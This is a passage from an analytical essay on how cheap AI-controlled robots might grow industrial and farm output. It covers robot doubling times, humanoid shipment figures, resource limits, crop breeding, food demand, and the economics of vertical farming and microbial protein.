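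Machinery hire has spread less in sub-Saharan Africa. A widely quoted estimate from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization is that people with hand tools still prepared about 65 per cent of the region's farmland in the mid-2000s. Several governments set up tractor-hire stations from the 1960s onwards, but most of the stations failed. Pingali, Bigot and Binswanger (1987) argued that many were set up too early. Where land is plentiful, farmers can leave a field to recover under bush for years and then clear it with fire and a hoe. To plough such a field, they would first have to dig out the stumps, which is worth doing only when land becomes scarce and they plant the same field every year.

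Tractor hire is also limited because neighbours all want to plough in the same few weeks after the first rain. An owner can lengthen the season by driving to districts where the rains come later. Phone services such as Hello Tractor, which began in Nigeria, match owners with groups of farmers. AI could improve the scheduling, but it would not add tractors for the busiest week.

### Whether AI would spread faster

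The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow this history and take decades to transform the economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites David's account of electrification. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from the slower changes firms must make to use them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so they would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

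Binder expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like earlier machines. Cars needed roads, fuel stations and people who could drive, whereas an AGI could read the manual, ask questions and start work. He adds that even a slow spread would only delay an industrial explosion, and he considers a few more years insignificant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

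The two sides also disagree about how fast people have taken up AI. Binder writes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024, within two years of its mass release, while computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But most of those people used it rarely, for a total of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did. People use AI much more now than in 2024. Even if Binder is right, though, the spread of generative AI is weak evidence about robots, because they are physical machines that can't be downloaded.

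Electrification is a good test of his comparison with skilled workers. Ten thousand extra electrical engineers in 1900 would have helped American factories, because working out new layouts and training people to design them took years. AI could supply that kind of expertise almost at once. It could also relieve the shortage of system integrators by choosing the equipment for a small bakery, simulating the line and writing the robots' programs. Narayanan and Kapoor object that much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it separately in each workplace. That would slow the first installations most, since an AI that had worked in a hundred bakeries would have less to learn in the next, provided the earlier bakeries let it reuse what it had learned.

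The extra engineers would not have made it profitable to knock down a sound steam-powered factory. Binder's comparison is stronger here than it first seems, because new workers can use a workplace's existing tools. A robot that could pick apples in an ordinary orchard, or stack shelves in an ordinary shop, could be used without rebuilding either. But Binder also expects producers to redesign work around machines, as factories eventually did around motors. The first gains could come quickly, and the larger ones only after new buildings went up.

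AI can give owners a better reason to scrap old equipment before it wears out. Suppose a new automated food factory costs $20 million and would save $2 million a year compared with the old one. The owner would need ten years to recover the money and might well keep the old factory. If better robots raised the saving to $5 million a year, the owner would recover the money in four years. The slow replacement of equipment would still delay the change, but by less than it did when the gains from new machines were small.

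Wages could speed up the spread of machines in some places and slow it in others. Expensive labour encouraged American manufacturers to rebuild their factories in the 1920s. If AI took over office jobs and the people who lost them looked for work in warehouses and on farms, wages there could fall, and robots would then save employers less money. Binder expects the opposite at first, with a building boom that draws more people into factories.

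In the poorest countries, wages are so low that better AI would not be enough to make robots pay for themselves quickly. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in 1,000 hours where labour costs $30 an hour. Where labour costs 50 cents an hour, it would need 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of non-stop work. To pay for itself in 1,000 hours there, the robot would have to cost $500. A hire service could keep it busy on many small farms, but farmers would not pay more than 50 cents an hour for the robot unless it worked faster or better than a person.

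## How fast robots and the factories that make them could multiply

To compete with a farm worker who earns 50 cents an hour, a robot would have to be so cheap that hardly any human labour could go into making it. In an industrial explosion, robots would supply that labour. At present, a company that doubles its machines also has to find more people to run them. If robots could do all the work of mining, smelting, machining and building, factories would make the robots that run them, and those robots would build more factories. Output could then keep doubling until materials, energy or human decisions stopped it.

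In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe a large set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together reproduce everything they contain, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first machines might look like people, because existing workplaces suit the human body, but later ones probably would not.

### Why robots would multiply more slowly than software

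Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up AI research before it transforms factories. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, happens entirely on computers, and produces documents an AI can learn from, while data on physical work are expensive to collect.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to multiply more slowly than AI once the process starts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Software is also much easier to copy. A company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

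### Two estimates of the first doubling

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity, such as the number of robots, takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two rough ways. Both methods assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that the machines themselves are no better than today's.

One method estimates the doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the source's note mistakenly has "billions"). If all that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, and they settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

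The calculation counts all manufacturing as new machinery, which overstates how fast factories could multiply, because some products, such as biscuits, can't be used to build more factories. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would put in three times the hours, and under AI direction it might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

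But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots every year, companies would also have to double the number of factories every year, and each robot's price would have to include about ten times as much of the factory's cost. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

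They tentatively expect the first doublings in the real world to take a few years each. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. The growth of these products is good evidence that one product can multiply quickly, but weak evidence that all of heavy industry can, because the economy had plenty of material to spare for them.

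### A maximum growth rate in a two-industry economy

Binder avoids the problem of missing suppliers by using an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to use data like these to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

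Imagine an economy with only two industries and 200 identical machines, half of them in factories and half in power stations:

| Industry | Machines installed | Electricity used in a year | Output in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine factories | 100 | 200 MWh | 100 machines |
| Power stations | 100 | None | 200 MWh |

One machine in ten wears out each year, so 20 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and the other 80 add to the stock. The economy grows from 200 machines to 280, or by 40 per cent. If the owners keep dividing the machines equally, it keeps growing at that rate each year and doubles in just over two years.

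The economy grows fastest, at 40 per cent, when its 200 machines are divided equally between factories and power stations. This maximum is its von Neumann growth rate. If 150 machines are in factories and 50 in power stations, there is only enough electricity to build 50 machines. If those numbers are reversed, the factories can build only 50 and most of the electricity is wasted. In both cases, the economy grows by 15 per cent after replacing the 20 machines that wear out.

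For hundreds of industries, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs. The maximum growth rate is the *g* at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with nothing left over for households. That mix includes almost no food because robots don't need it.

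### How fast the American economy could double

Binder applied this method to US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and found that output could double roughly every year once robots and computers replaced workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer technical version of the analysis, adds complications one at a time. The table converts that paper's growth rates into doubling times.

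| What the calculation includes | Years to double, current working hours | Years to double, round-the-clock work |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption by households | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in about two years at current working hours. Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands, but even with these delays, output doubles in well under two years.

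Consumption has the largest effect on the doubling time. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. In the last row of the table, households consume roughly half of the output that could have gone into growth. The doubling time there is longer because the row also includes lags and more expensive materials.

Other industrial countries have similar results. In a simpler calculation that assumes free labour, the average doubling time is 1.3 years, and Germany's is 1.8.

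### What the first years would mean for food

The American economy cannot grow at its maximum rate immediately, because it has too many shops and offices and too few factories that make machines. The two-industry economy has a similar problem if it starts with 50 machines in factories and 150 in power stations. If its owners put every new machine into the factories until the two industries are in balance, it grows by 15 per cent in the first year and 31 per cent in the second, and reaches 40 per cent only in the third.

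Binder modelled this transition for the United States with 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and expensive to expand. It then doubles again in about two more years. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In the main version of the model, household consumption stays at its present level while industry expands. Four years into an industrial explosion, people could therefore be eating the same amount of food as now, even with the country generating twice as much electricity.

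Food might become more expensive at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise in the short run. Tractor makers would compete for steel and motors with companies building robot factories. A meat plant might lose its cutters to better-paid construction jobs.

Farms would also be weak bidders for robots. A bakery or food warehouse that ran day and night could afford to pay far more for a robot than an orchard could, because a harvest is so short. Growers might struggle to borrow, too. If investors could double their money in a year or two by building robot factories, few would lend at today's interest rates to someone planting apple trees that take years to bear fruit.

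The shortage of robots on farms would eventually end. If the United States had 50 million robots, 5 per cent of them would roughly equal its number of farm jobs. A government worried about food prices could reserve some robots for farms before the total got that high. But Binder estimates that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold before everyone could live as well as a wealthy American. Demand from other buyers could therefore stay strong for three or four doublings of output.

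### How many humanoids companies make now

Research firms and industry groups disagree about how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. The figures below come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

| Who counted | Shipments covered | Robots |
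|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese companies | More than 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | More than 40,000 |

The figures probably vary so widely because the organisations define a humanoid, or a shipment, differently, but they agree that growth is fast. IDC's figure is 432 per cent higher than a year earlier, which means shipments doubled about every five months. That is faster than the roughly yearly doubling that Binder calculates for a whole economy using 2017 methods. However, people still build these robots, and shipments are small compared with the 603,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

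Forecasters expect the growth to continue. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). The research firm Berg Insight expects worldwide shipments to reach 26 million a year by 2040 (AZoRobotics, *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040*, 2026). Starting from about 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to double nine times in 14 years, or once every 19 months, which is a little faster than solar panels have grown.

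Tesla has some of the largest plans for humanoid robots and a poor record of meeting its targets. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company planned to build roughly 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year. By late August it had built only a few hundred (Quartz, *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall*, 2025). In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla's factories were not using the robots in any material way (Electrek, *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*, 2026).

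Tesla's production has since risen from a few dozen robots in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, although Tesla kept most of them for testing and data collection (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). By October the company had installed most of a production line in California designed to make a million robots a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. Other companies would receive their first robots around the end of 2027.

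Tesla is also preparing a production line in Texas and eventually wants it to make 10 million robots a year (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). In December 2026, Musk said large-scale production would likely start in the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

A production line's design capacity can be a poor guide to its output. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the scarcest one determines how many robots Tesla can finish (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If Tesla has motors for 20,000 robots but reliable hands for only 500, it can complete only 500.

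### From 40,000 robots to 900 million

Roughly 900 million people work on farms worldwide. That is 22,500 times the 40,000 humanoid robots in the highest shipment count for the first half of 2026, so the number of robots would need to double 14 to 15 times to match. The disagreement about current shipments hardly affects this estimate, because starting from 20,000 robots adds only one doubling.

| Doubling time | Years from 40,000 to 900 million |
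|---|---|
| Six years, the recent pace for all robots | 87 |
| Two years | 29 |
| One year | 14.5 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | A little under 6 |

The last row reflects how costs tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar use cost data from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They think their number could eventually double in weeks or even days, by analogy with fast-breeding animals such as rats and fruit flies.

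That row is much harder to believe than the others because its final doublings take about three weeks each. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest-built large factories ever, took 168 days to construct. Companies would need entirely different manufacturing methods long before the end of the row's schedule.

Steady doubling can also look unimpressive until late. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about 41 million after ten years, less than 5 per cent of the number of farm workers. Robots would match the number of farm workers about four and a half years later.

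The number of farm workers is only a rough guide to how many robots farms would need. Most of the robots would go to other industries, and some would wear out. A robot that worked around the clock could do the work of about four people, which would cut the number of doublings needed by two, but few farm jobs last all day and all year.

### Automation and fixed recipes

Binder's results depend on machines doing every job in mining, metalworking, construction and power generation, which today's robots cannot do. If a few tasks still required people, workers freed from the other tasks could do them for a while, but the supply of workers would eventually limit growth again.

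The calculation also keeps each industry's "recipe", its mix of goods and equipment, as it was in 2017. Binder considers this conservative, because a factory without people could do without offices and run all night. However, the recipes are averages in dollars, which can hide a shortage of one essential part. A table of 400 industries would not have revealed Tesla's trouble with robot hands, for example. The 2017 tables also have no industry that makes humanoids, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* represents that industry as a blend of 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment.

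China's growth is another reason for caution. In the 2000s China invested around 40 per cent of its output and had a huge number of workers ready to leave farming, yet its economy took about seven years to double. Much of the money went into housing and roads, which do not make machines, and workers had to move and learn new jobs. A robot economy could avoid some of those delays, but no country's economy has come close to doubling in Binder's 20 months.

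### Permits and finance

With round-the-clock work, lengthening the average wait for new buildings from zero to two years raises the doubling time only from 10.5 to 17 months. But a few projects can take far longer than the average. The SunZia power line in the south-western United States was proposed about 17 years before construction began in 2023, and electricity is already the slow industry in Binder's transition.

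Binder accepts that regulation will slow the process but doubts it can stop it, because companies would build in whichever state or country allowed them to. This argument is convincing for robot factories, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for mines, which have to be where the ore is.

Binder also expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries started out equal but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years. This gives countries a strong incentive to invest once robots can build factories, but investors have to pay for the first factories before anyone knows whether they will work. 易 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's capital spending was more than double its level a year earlier and its net profit was 43 per cent lower, while Optimus brought in no separate revenue. A few more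 missed targets could make investors less willing to pay, which would delay the start of an industrial explosion more than it would slow a later stage.

### Oil, copper and magnets

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion of those barrels, and expanding the economy fivefold would take more than all of them. An economy powered by nuclear plants, or by solar panels and batteries, could keep growing but would take about a year and a half to double, not counting construction delays or the output that people consume instead of reinvesting.

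There is enough copper for the first few doublings, but mines would have to produce it far faster. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment and buildings would require about as much again, roughly 800 million tonnes. Mining that much would take 35 years at today's output of 23 million tonnes a year. The robot industry's first doublings would need only a small fraction of this, because the industry would start so small. Aluminium can also replace copper in many cables. Aluminium cables have to be thicker but weigh half as much.

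Poorer ores barely reduce growth in the calculation because mining is a small part of the economy. This reasoning covers the cost of opening more mines but not the time it takes, which is often more than ten years for a new copper mine.

Robots also need magnets for their motors. The strongest magnets contain rare earths, and those that must withstand heat usually include dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4 per cent of their weight. If each of 900 million robots used 3 kilograms of such magnets, with 3 per cent dysprosium, they would need 81,000 tonnes of dysprosium in total. Miners have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths to get one tonne of dysprosium, so they would have to produce 4 to 8 million tonnes of rare earths, or 10 to 20 years of output at the 2024 rate. Known rare earth reserves are more than ten times that amount.

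Manufacturers could use ferrite magnets instead, which contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would have to be larger and heavier. That would matter little in a wheeled warehouse robot, but much more in an arm that has to reach between branches without breaking them.

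## What cheap robot labour would not speed up on a farm

A strawberry farm with unlimited free robots could pick every berry on the day it ripened, but the berries would not ripen any sooner. Once labour costs almost nothing, output of most foods depends on how fast the plants and animals grow, how much land, water and fertiliser there is, and how much people want to eat.

### Seasons, herds and orchards

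Spring wheat takes about four months from sowing to harvest, and in most places the climate allows only one crop of it a year. A modern apple orchard bears its first worthwhile crop after about three years and a full one a few years later. Pigs reach slaughter weight about six months after birth.

Cattle are the slowest to multiply. Suppose a rancher has 100 beef cows that produce 86 calves a year, 43 of them female. A heifer has her first calf at about two years old, and a tenth of the cows die or become too old each year. Even if the rancher keeps every heifer, the herd grows by only about 25 per cent a year and takes just over three years to double. The rancher also has no heifers to sell for meat during those years, so beef production has to fall before it can rise.

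Breeders can shorten growing times. In 1925 an American chicken took about 112 days to reach a market weight of 2.5 pounds, and today's chickens grow to more than 6 pounds in about 47 days. But that improvement took most of a century, even in an animal with short generations.

### Breeding a new crop variety

Conventional breeding takes about 7 to 10 years, according to *Advances in Functional Genomics for Exploring Abiotic Stress Tolerance Mechanisms in Cereals*. The table shows a typical breakdown of that time for wheat.

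| Step | Years | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two parents and cross them | 1 | The choice, but not the growth of the seed |
| Grow and select offspring until they breed true | 2–4 | Much of it |
| Compare the best lines in fields in several regions | 2–3 | The analysis, but not the seasons |
| Pass official tests and grow enough seed to sell | 2 | The paperwork |

The largest time savings are in the second step. In genomic selection, breeders measure some plants in the field, read their DNA and train a model to predict from DNA alone how well other plants will perform. They can then discard poor plants as seedlings. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in plant breeding* reports that this has cut the breeding cycle by up to half at CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre in Mexico. Breeders can also grow plants faster under lamps. *Microorganisms as Potential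 Accelerators of Speed Breeding* describes work in which an algorithm adjusted the light and temperature for maize and cut each generation from 90 days to 56, allowing six generations a year instead of four.

*Identification of Genes Accurately Predicting Fiber Length for AI-Powered Gene-Based Breeding*, a paper on cotton, claims that AI can make breeding 5 to 8 years faster by choosing parents, crosses and offspring based on their genes. These steps all come before field trials in several locations. If a ten-year programme spends five years on crossing and selection, and AI cuts that to one, the new variety still takes six years.

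Field trials need several seasons because a variety that does best in a wet year may fail in a dry one. Cheap robots could help by planting trials at hundreds of sites, since some would be dry and others wet even in a single year. Multiplying seed also takes time. A farmer who sows 150 kilograms of wheat on a hectare might harvest 6 tonnes, 40 times as much. At that rate, one kilogram of a new variety becomes 2,560 tonnes after four harvests, enough to sow about 17,000 hectares. Seed growers can speed this up by sowing more thinly, but they still need several harvests to supply a large country.

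Gene editing can avoid some of the crossing by changing a gene directly in a variety that farmers already like. In May 2025 India announced its first two gene-edited rice varieties. Government scientists reported that one yielded 19 per cent more than its parent and ripened about 20 days earlier, though opponents of the technology dispute the trial data. That spring, American regulators also approved pigs edited to resist a serious viral disease. Editing works best for traits that depend on one or a few genes, but yield usually depends on many.

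### More research for the same growth in yields

AI could also do more of the research behind new varieties, but crop research has needed ever more effort to produce similar gains. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of American crop yields with the research aimed at raising them. It calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing public and private research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, and defines research productivity as the growth rate of yields divided by that number.

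The table covers research on seed from 1969 to 2009. The last column follows from the other two.

| Crop | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Yield growth at the end, % of its starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23.0 | 52.2 | 44 |
| Soybeans | 23.4 | 18.7 | 125 |
| Cotton | 10.6 | 3.8 | 279 |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 11.7 | 52 |

Research effort on maize was 23 times as large at the end of the period as at the start, yet maize yields were growing less than half as fast. Across the four crops, yields have grown by an average of about 1.5 per cent a year since 1960.

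If research on weeds, pests and diseases counts too, research productivity fell by about 4 per cent a year instead of 6, and for cotton it rose. Yields also don't fully measure what the research achieved. Some of it made crops easier to grow, and some prevented losses to new diseases.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. If that rate applied to seeds, research effort in maize breeding would grow as much in one year as it previously did in 40. That could quickly produce many better plant designs. But much of the spending that Bloom and colleagues count paid for field trials, greenhouses and laboratory work, which would not grow nearly as fast.

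### Where better farming could add the most

Farmers in many countries could grow much more with the varieties they already have. The yield gap is the difference between what farmers harvest and what a well-managed crop could yield in the same climate. Mueller, Gerber and colleagues estimated in 2012 that fully closing it would raise world production of most major crops by 45 to 70 per cent.

Most of the room to raise yields is in poorer countries. Maize farmers in sub-Saharan Africa harvest roughly a fifth of what their rainfall would allow, while the best American and European grain farmers reach about 80 per cent, which is close to the practical limit. If the potential yield is 8 tonnes a hectare, an African farmer who went from 20 to 80 per cent of it would harvest 6.4 tonnes instead of 1.6. An American farmer already at 80 per cent would gain almost nothing from extra labour.

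Robots could close part of the African yield gap, because hand weeding takes a large share of farmers' time and late weeding or planting reduces the harvest. But a tonne of maize grain contains about 15 kilograms of nitrogen, so a harvest of 6.4 tonnes per hectare removes nearly 100 kilograms. Farmers in the region apply only about 20 kilograms of fertiliser nutrients per hectare. Robots could collect manure, plant beans that add nitrogen to the soil, and dig ponds and terraces, but this would not replace most of the missing fertiliser, which someone has to manufacture, transport and pay for.

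Cheap robot labour would do even less about the weather. American farmers had much the same machines in 2012 as in 2011, but drought cut the average maize yield from 147 bushels an acre to 123. Irrigation would have replaced the missing rain where rivers and aquifers had water to spare, but a good forecast would not have. Robots could also clear new farmland, which would raise output quickly but destroy forests and grasslands.

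### Why people would not eat much more

Cheap robots would lower the cost of food, but people who are already well fed would not eat much more of it. The German statistician Ernst Engel observed in 1857 that richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern called Engel's law. In 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture, the richest fifth of American households had about 13 times the after-tax income of the poorest fifth but spent only about three times as much on food. Much of the extra money went on restaurant meals and more expensive ingredients, and the richer households also had more people to feed.

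The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If this elasticity is 0.3 for food, doubling everyone's income raises demand for food by about 23 per cent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). If output per farm worker also doubles, farms need about 38 per cent fewer workers to meet that demand (1.23 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.62).

Growing the same harvest on half the land requires doubling the yield. A robot that picks the same apples as a person frees the picker for other work, but the orchard takes up as much land as before. Better varieties or more fertiliser can free land by raising yields, and tractors freed land by replacing horses, which had needed it for feed.

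Demand could still grow quickly in poorer countries. The United Nations estimates that about 670 million people did not get enough to eat in 2024, and many others would buy more meat if they could afford it. Producing a kilogram of chicken takes about two kilograms of feed, and beef takes several times that, so demand for crops can keep rising after people have enough calories.

### Approval of new seeds and foods

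In the European Union, new varieties of the main field crops must pass official trials, which usually take two seasons, before companies can sell the seed. A new genetically modified trait took an average of 16.5 years and $115 million to go from discovery to market, according to a 2022 survey of seed companies by the consultancy AgbioInvestor. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants more like conventional ones, which could bring those crops to farmers much sooner.

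New foods face similar delays. The EU requires approval for any food that people there did not eat to a significant degree before May 1997. The Finnish company Solar Foods applied in 2021 to sell Solein, a protein-rich powder made from bacteria. FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient* reports that the European Food Safety Authority judged it safe in November 2026. Protein Report's *21st.BIO seeks EU clearance for microbial milk protein* (2026) forecasts a European Commission vote within another seven to nine months. Shoppers in Singapore and the United States could already buy products containing Solein. American law let the company establish the ingredient's safety itself, without waiting for a government decision.

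AI could write an application in a day and check it for missing data. Animal feeding studies would still take months, and regulators would need time to ask questions and vote. Governments could shorten these stages, but they might be less willing to do so if AI began producing hundreds of unfamiliar foods.

### Growing wheat under lamps

Indoor farms avoid seasons, bad weather and most pests. Some, called vertical farms, grow plants in stacked layers under artificial light. *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* describes a simulation of a 100-layer wheat farm that produced a crop every 70 days and yielded 6,000 times as much per hectare as a field. Electricity would limit such a farm far more than land or growing time.

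Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025), in *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*, explain how to estimate the cost:

1. A kilogram of dry plant matter contains about 4,000 kilocalories, or a little under 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy.
2. The best vertical farms turn about 2 per cent of their electricity into energy in the plant, so a kilogram takes roughly 250 kWh.
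3. Only about half of a wheat plant is grain, so a kilogram of wheat takes about 500 kWh.
4. At 4 cents per kWh, a low price, that electricity costs $20.

The electricity needed to grow a kilogram of wheat indoors under electric light would cost about $20, roughly a hundred times the 20 cents or so that the wheat sells for. Growing the world's annual wheat crop of about 800 million tonnes this way would take 400,000 terawatt-hours, around 13 times the electricity the world now generates in a year.

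Powering the lamps with solar panels would not save land either. A hectare of solar farm in a sunny place generates about 1 million kWh a year, enough to grow 2 tonnes of wheat under lamps. An average hectare of wheat field yields about 3.5 tonnes directly from sunlight. But the panels could stand in a desert, where wheat would not grow.

Lettuce and tomatoes are much better suited to vertical farms because they are about 95 per cent water. Lovat and colleagues estimate that the electricity to grow a kilogram of either costs about 50 cents, roughly what farmers receive for it. That leaves nothing to pay for the building, equipment or staff.

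Investors in indoor farming lost money because those margins were so narrow. ElevenFlo's *Plenty Unlimited* reports 14 bankruptcies among indoor-growing companies in 2025. The largest was that of Plenty, an American company that had raised nearly $1 billion. Investors valued it at $1.9 billion in 2022 and less than $15 million by January 2025. It had closed its lettuce farm in California a month earlier, partly because energy prices were rising. Plenty came out of bankruptcy in May 2025 and now concentrates on strawberries, which sell for more. Freight Farms, which fitted out shipping containers as small farms, closed on 30 April 2025, according to Gerber's *Freight Farms shuts down, files for bankruptcy* (2025).

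Another vertical farming company, 80 Acres Farms of Ohio, began to close in August 2026 after a possible sale fell through (Wenk 2026, *Vertical farming startup shuts down metro Atlanta operations*). Its bankruptcy filing listed debts of at least $100 million (Law360, *Urban Farm Startup 80 Acres Files Ch. 7 With $100M-Plus Debt*).

Besides electricity, the causes included rising interest rates and several companies' decisions to expand before their first farms made money. AgNavigator's *Plenty’s plight highlights need for new funding models in vertical farming* (2025) points out that venture capitalists want returns within five to ten years, which suits software better than farms full of expensive equipment. Free robot labour would remove the wage bill, but vertical farms would still have to compete with greenhouses, which get most of their light from the sun. Greenhouse tomatoes can yield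 more than 500 tonnes a hectare, at least 15 times as much as outdoor ones, according to *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land*.

### Protein from microbes and meat from cells

Microbes can make protein with far less electricity than plants grown under lamps. Solar Foods makes Solein by feeding bacteria hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a little ammonia in a tank, then drying them into a powder. The hydrogen comes from splitting water with electricity. Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, calculate that a large plant would use 70 to 73 kWh per kilogram of protein. Wheat is about 12 per cent protein, so growing a kilogram of protein in wheat under lamps would take around 4,200 kWh.

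Fasihi and colleagues estimate that at the sunniest and windiest sites a first commercial plant could make protein for €5.50 to €6.10 a kilogram in 2028, falling to €4.00 to €4.50 in 2030 and €2.10 to €2.30 by 2050. The later figures depend on building many large plants, and two of the team work for Solar Foods, which makes the protein Solein. Protein in soybean meal costs well under €1 a kilogram, so Solein must first compete with more expensive ingredients. AgFunderNews' *Solar Foods CEO on scaling up protein from thin air* reports that its price is in line with whey protein.

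Other microbial foods are closer to competing. Bacteria that feed on methane can make protein-rich feed for about $1,600 a tonne, which is competitive with fishmeal, according to *Sustainable proteins for future food systems*. The same review finds that mycoprotein, made from a fungus, can compete with beef but not with cheap chicken.

Bacteria multiply within hours, so their output is limited by how fast companies can build tanks. Solar Foods is expanding its present factory to 230 tonnes a year and hopes to open a 3,200-tonne plant in late 2028, according to AgFunderNews' *Solar Foods wins $89.2m backing for ‘protein from air’ factory*. The plant's first phase needs €134 million. Spread over 20 years without interest, that is about €2.10 per kilogram of powder, several times the price of soybean meal. Robots that built factories cheaply could therefore help microbial protein production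 more than field robots could help wheat production.

Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in similar tanks, is more expensive, and its cost is less certain. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* compares a 2024 estimate that chicken cells cost about $6 a pound with a 2021 estimate of $17 to $23. One major disagreement is over the price of amino acids, the nutrients from which cells make protein. An analysis by the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, suggests that the higher estimate may assume a price 2 to 10 times too high. Even $6 is several times the wholesale price of chicken, and it covers only the cells, before they are made into a finished product.

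Investors have become more cautious about cultivated meat. GFI's *State of the Industry* reports that cultivated meat and seafood companies raised $73.9 million in 2025, about half as much as in 2024. Food Engineering's *Cultured Meat Faces Old and New Obstacles* lists seven American states that have banned cultivated meat or suspended its sale.

### What very cheap energy would change

Lovat and colleagues cite projections that electricity could cost as little as 1 or 2 cents per kWh by 2050, although an industrial explosion might make it more expensive at first. If electricity became very cheap, outdoor farming would benefit long before anyone grew wheat under lamps. The table compares three ways of using electricity to grow a kilogram of wheat. It assumes each kilogram needs 25 grams of nitrogen and a cubic metre of water, and it leaves out equipment and pumping.

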